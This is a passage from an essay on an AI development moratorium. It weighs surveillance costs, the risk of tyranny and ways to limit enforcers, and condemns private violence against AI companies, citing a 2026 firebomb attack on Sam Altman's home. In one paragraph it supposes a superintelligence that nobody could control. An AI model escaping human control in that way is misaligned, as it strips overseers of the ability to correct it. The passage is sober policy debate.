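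How quickly training costs fall depends mostly on progress in algorithms. Barnett cites a historical trend in which the price of computation halves every two to three years. If it halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $1 million today would cost about $62,500 in ten years. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the same run would cost about $1. Restricting research on algorithms could therefore spare everyone else a great deal of surveillance, but it would put AI researchers under more of it. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumer computers might be impossible and would be morally undesirable.

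Barnett also doubts that a temporary pause would stay temporary. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out. Barnett would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he wants strong evidence first. In 2023 he thought the arguments for catastrophe had little connection to the behavior of real systems. The incidents of 2026 weaken that objection, though they fall well short of showing that a catastrophe is imminent.

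*AI pause will likely backfire* goes further and argues that the institutions needed for a global pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. The threshold formula can include this risk. Suppose a moratorium cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. If permanent tyranny would be as bad as extinction, the moratorium does more harm than good once it raises the chance of tyranny by more than five percentage points. If tyranny would be half as bad, the limit is ten points. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of tyranny either.

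Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarianism, but think the present course creates more. A private company would probably build the first superintelligence, perhaps with help from government agencies, and they estimate that one to ten people might control it. If it obeyed them, those people could gain more economic and military power than anyone has ever had, and might keep it permanently. A halt would give the public time to prevent that.

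This is a strong reply to anyone who expects people to be able to control a superintelligence. It adds little for someone who is certain that nobody could control one, because then the builders would not rule the world either. It also compares the treaty only with an unregulated race, but a government could reduce the concentration of power by licensing AI companies and limiting what their owners may do, without the draft treaty's restrictions on research.

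### Putting limits on the enforcers

A narrow mandate is the simplest protection. It could let inspectors check chips and large training runs but bar them from passing what they learn to the tax office or investigating political speech. Legislators would have to approve any extension to another technology. But a new method of building AI might fall outside the mandate, and the enforcers would then have to wait for permission to act.

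Expiry dates would make governments justify their powers again. Under MIRI's draft agreement, members would hold a review conference every three years, but the agreement would continue unless they changed it. Governments would be less likely to keep a law out of habit if it lapsed without a new vote. Developers might wait for the law to lapse, so a long term makes sense for routine inspections. Permission to attack a particular site could expire after a few weeks, because the evidence about that site would soon be out of date.

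Courts can protect researchers and companies by reviewing warrants, hearing appeals and awarding compensation for mistakes. A government that has planned an inspection for months has time to ask a judge to approve it. Courts would have more trouble with an urgent strike abroad, since few judges could assess the technical evidence in a day and a foreign owner might have no right to appear in court.

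Publishing the evidence would let outsiders find errors, but it might also expose spies or teach others how to build a dangerous system. MIRI describes test results on new models as secret by default, and its draft lets the technical body's director release details only if that is necessary to reduce the risk of extinction. A government could at least publish its estimates for each step and give the secret evidence to somebody independent. In *Toward a Drone Accountability Regime*, Buchanan and Keohane propose an ombudsperson with broad authority to investigate and publicize abuses in drone strikes. They also propose that states set procedures beforehand and publicly justify strikes afterwards. The same arrangement could apply to attacks on data centers. If the government also gave its evidence to the ombudsperson before an attack, it could not invent a better case later.

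### Why advocates reject private violence

If enforcement is worth some deaths when catastrophe is probable enough, someone who thinks it is might conclude that they should attack AI companies themselves. Leading advocates of a moratorium reject such attacks, for good reasons that don't depend on how probable catastrophe is.

No private person has the authority to decide that others should die for a disputed forecast. Legislators can debate a law and voters can remove them from office, but a lone attacker answers to nobody, gives the victims no hearing and offers them none of the predictability that Yudkowsky wants from a treaty. The unilateralist's curse, the risk that at least one of many independent actors will misjudge and act, is also far worse among individuals than among states. If a million people worried about AI and one in 100,000 wrongly decided that violence was justified, there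 would be ten attackers.

Violence would not reduce the risk for long, either. Companies can replace staff and rebuild offices, and their competitors would carry on. Attacks would also undermine the moratorium that advocates want, which needs the support of legislators and rival governments, as well as researchers willing to report violations. People who fear for their lives are less likely to cooperate, and companies under attack have a reason to hide the facilities that inspectors would need to find.

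Such attacks have already happened. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after an apparent threat from a man previously associated with the protest group Stop AI, WIRED reported. On April 10, 2026, somebody attacked the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with an incendiary device. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about human extinction from AI (The Decoder, *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home*, 2026). Prosecutors say that fear of extinction motivated him, and investigators reportedly found a plan to kill Altman, along with a list of other people in the industry (Israel National News, *Assassination attempt targets Jewish OpenAI CEO*). Police also investigated a separate shooting at the house but had not established a connection. On July 8, a judge set a date for the accused man's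 preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, condemned the attack and called violence "antithetical to everything we stand for". It said that the man had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over about two years and had no other involvement. According to The Decoder, he wrote there in December that it was time to act, and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. The Zambian Observer's *A flaming Molotov cocktail hits OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home* quotes Stop AI as also saying that it did not condone any violence.

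Altman thought heated language had made him less safe. He mentioned an "incendiary" article about him and wrote that "words have power too", according to NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Hints 'AI Anxiety' Behind Attack On His Home*. The Indian Express' *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's house* quotes his post, in which he also accepted that much criticism of his industry comes from sincere and valid concern, and asked people to calm their rhetoric and tactics.

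His warning applies to campaigners as well as journalists. Anyone who says that a few named executives are about to kill everyone should expect that a disturbed or desperate listener may take it as a reason to attack them. But Altman himself also warned of extinction, writing in 2015 that superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. People who believe that can hardly be expected to keep it secret, but they can be honest about their uncertainty and say plainly that the danger does not justify hurting anyone. PauseAI argues that peaceful campaigns make violence less likely, because frightened people who have no legitimate way to be heard may act alone.
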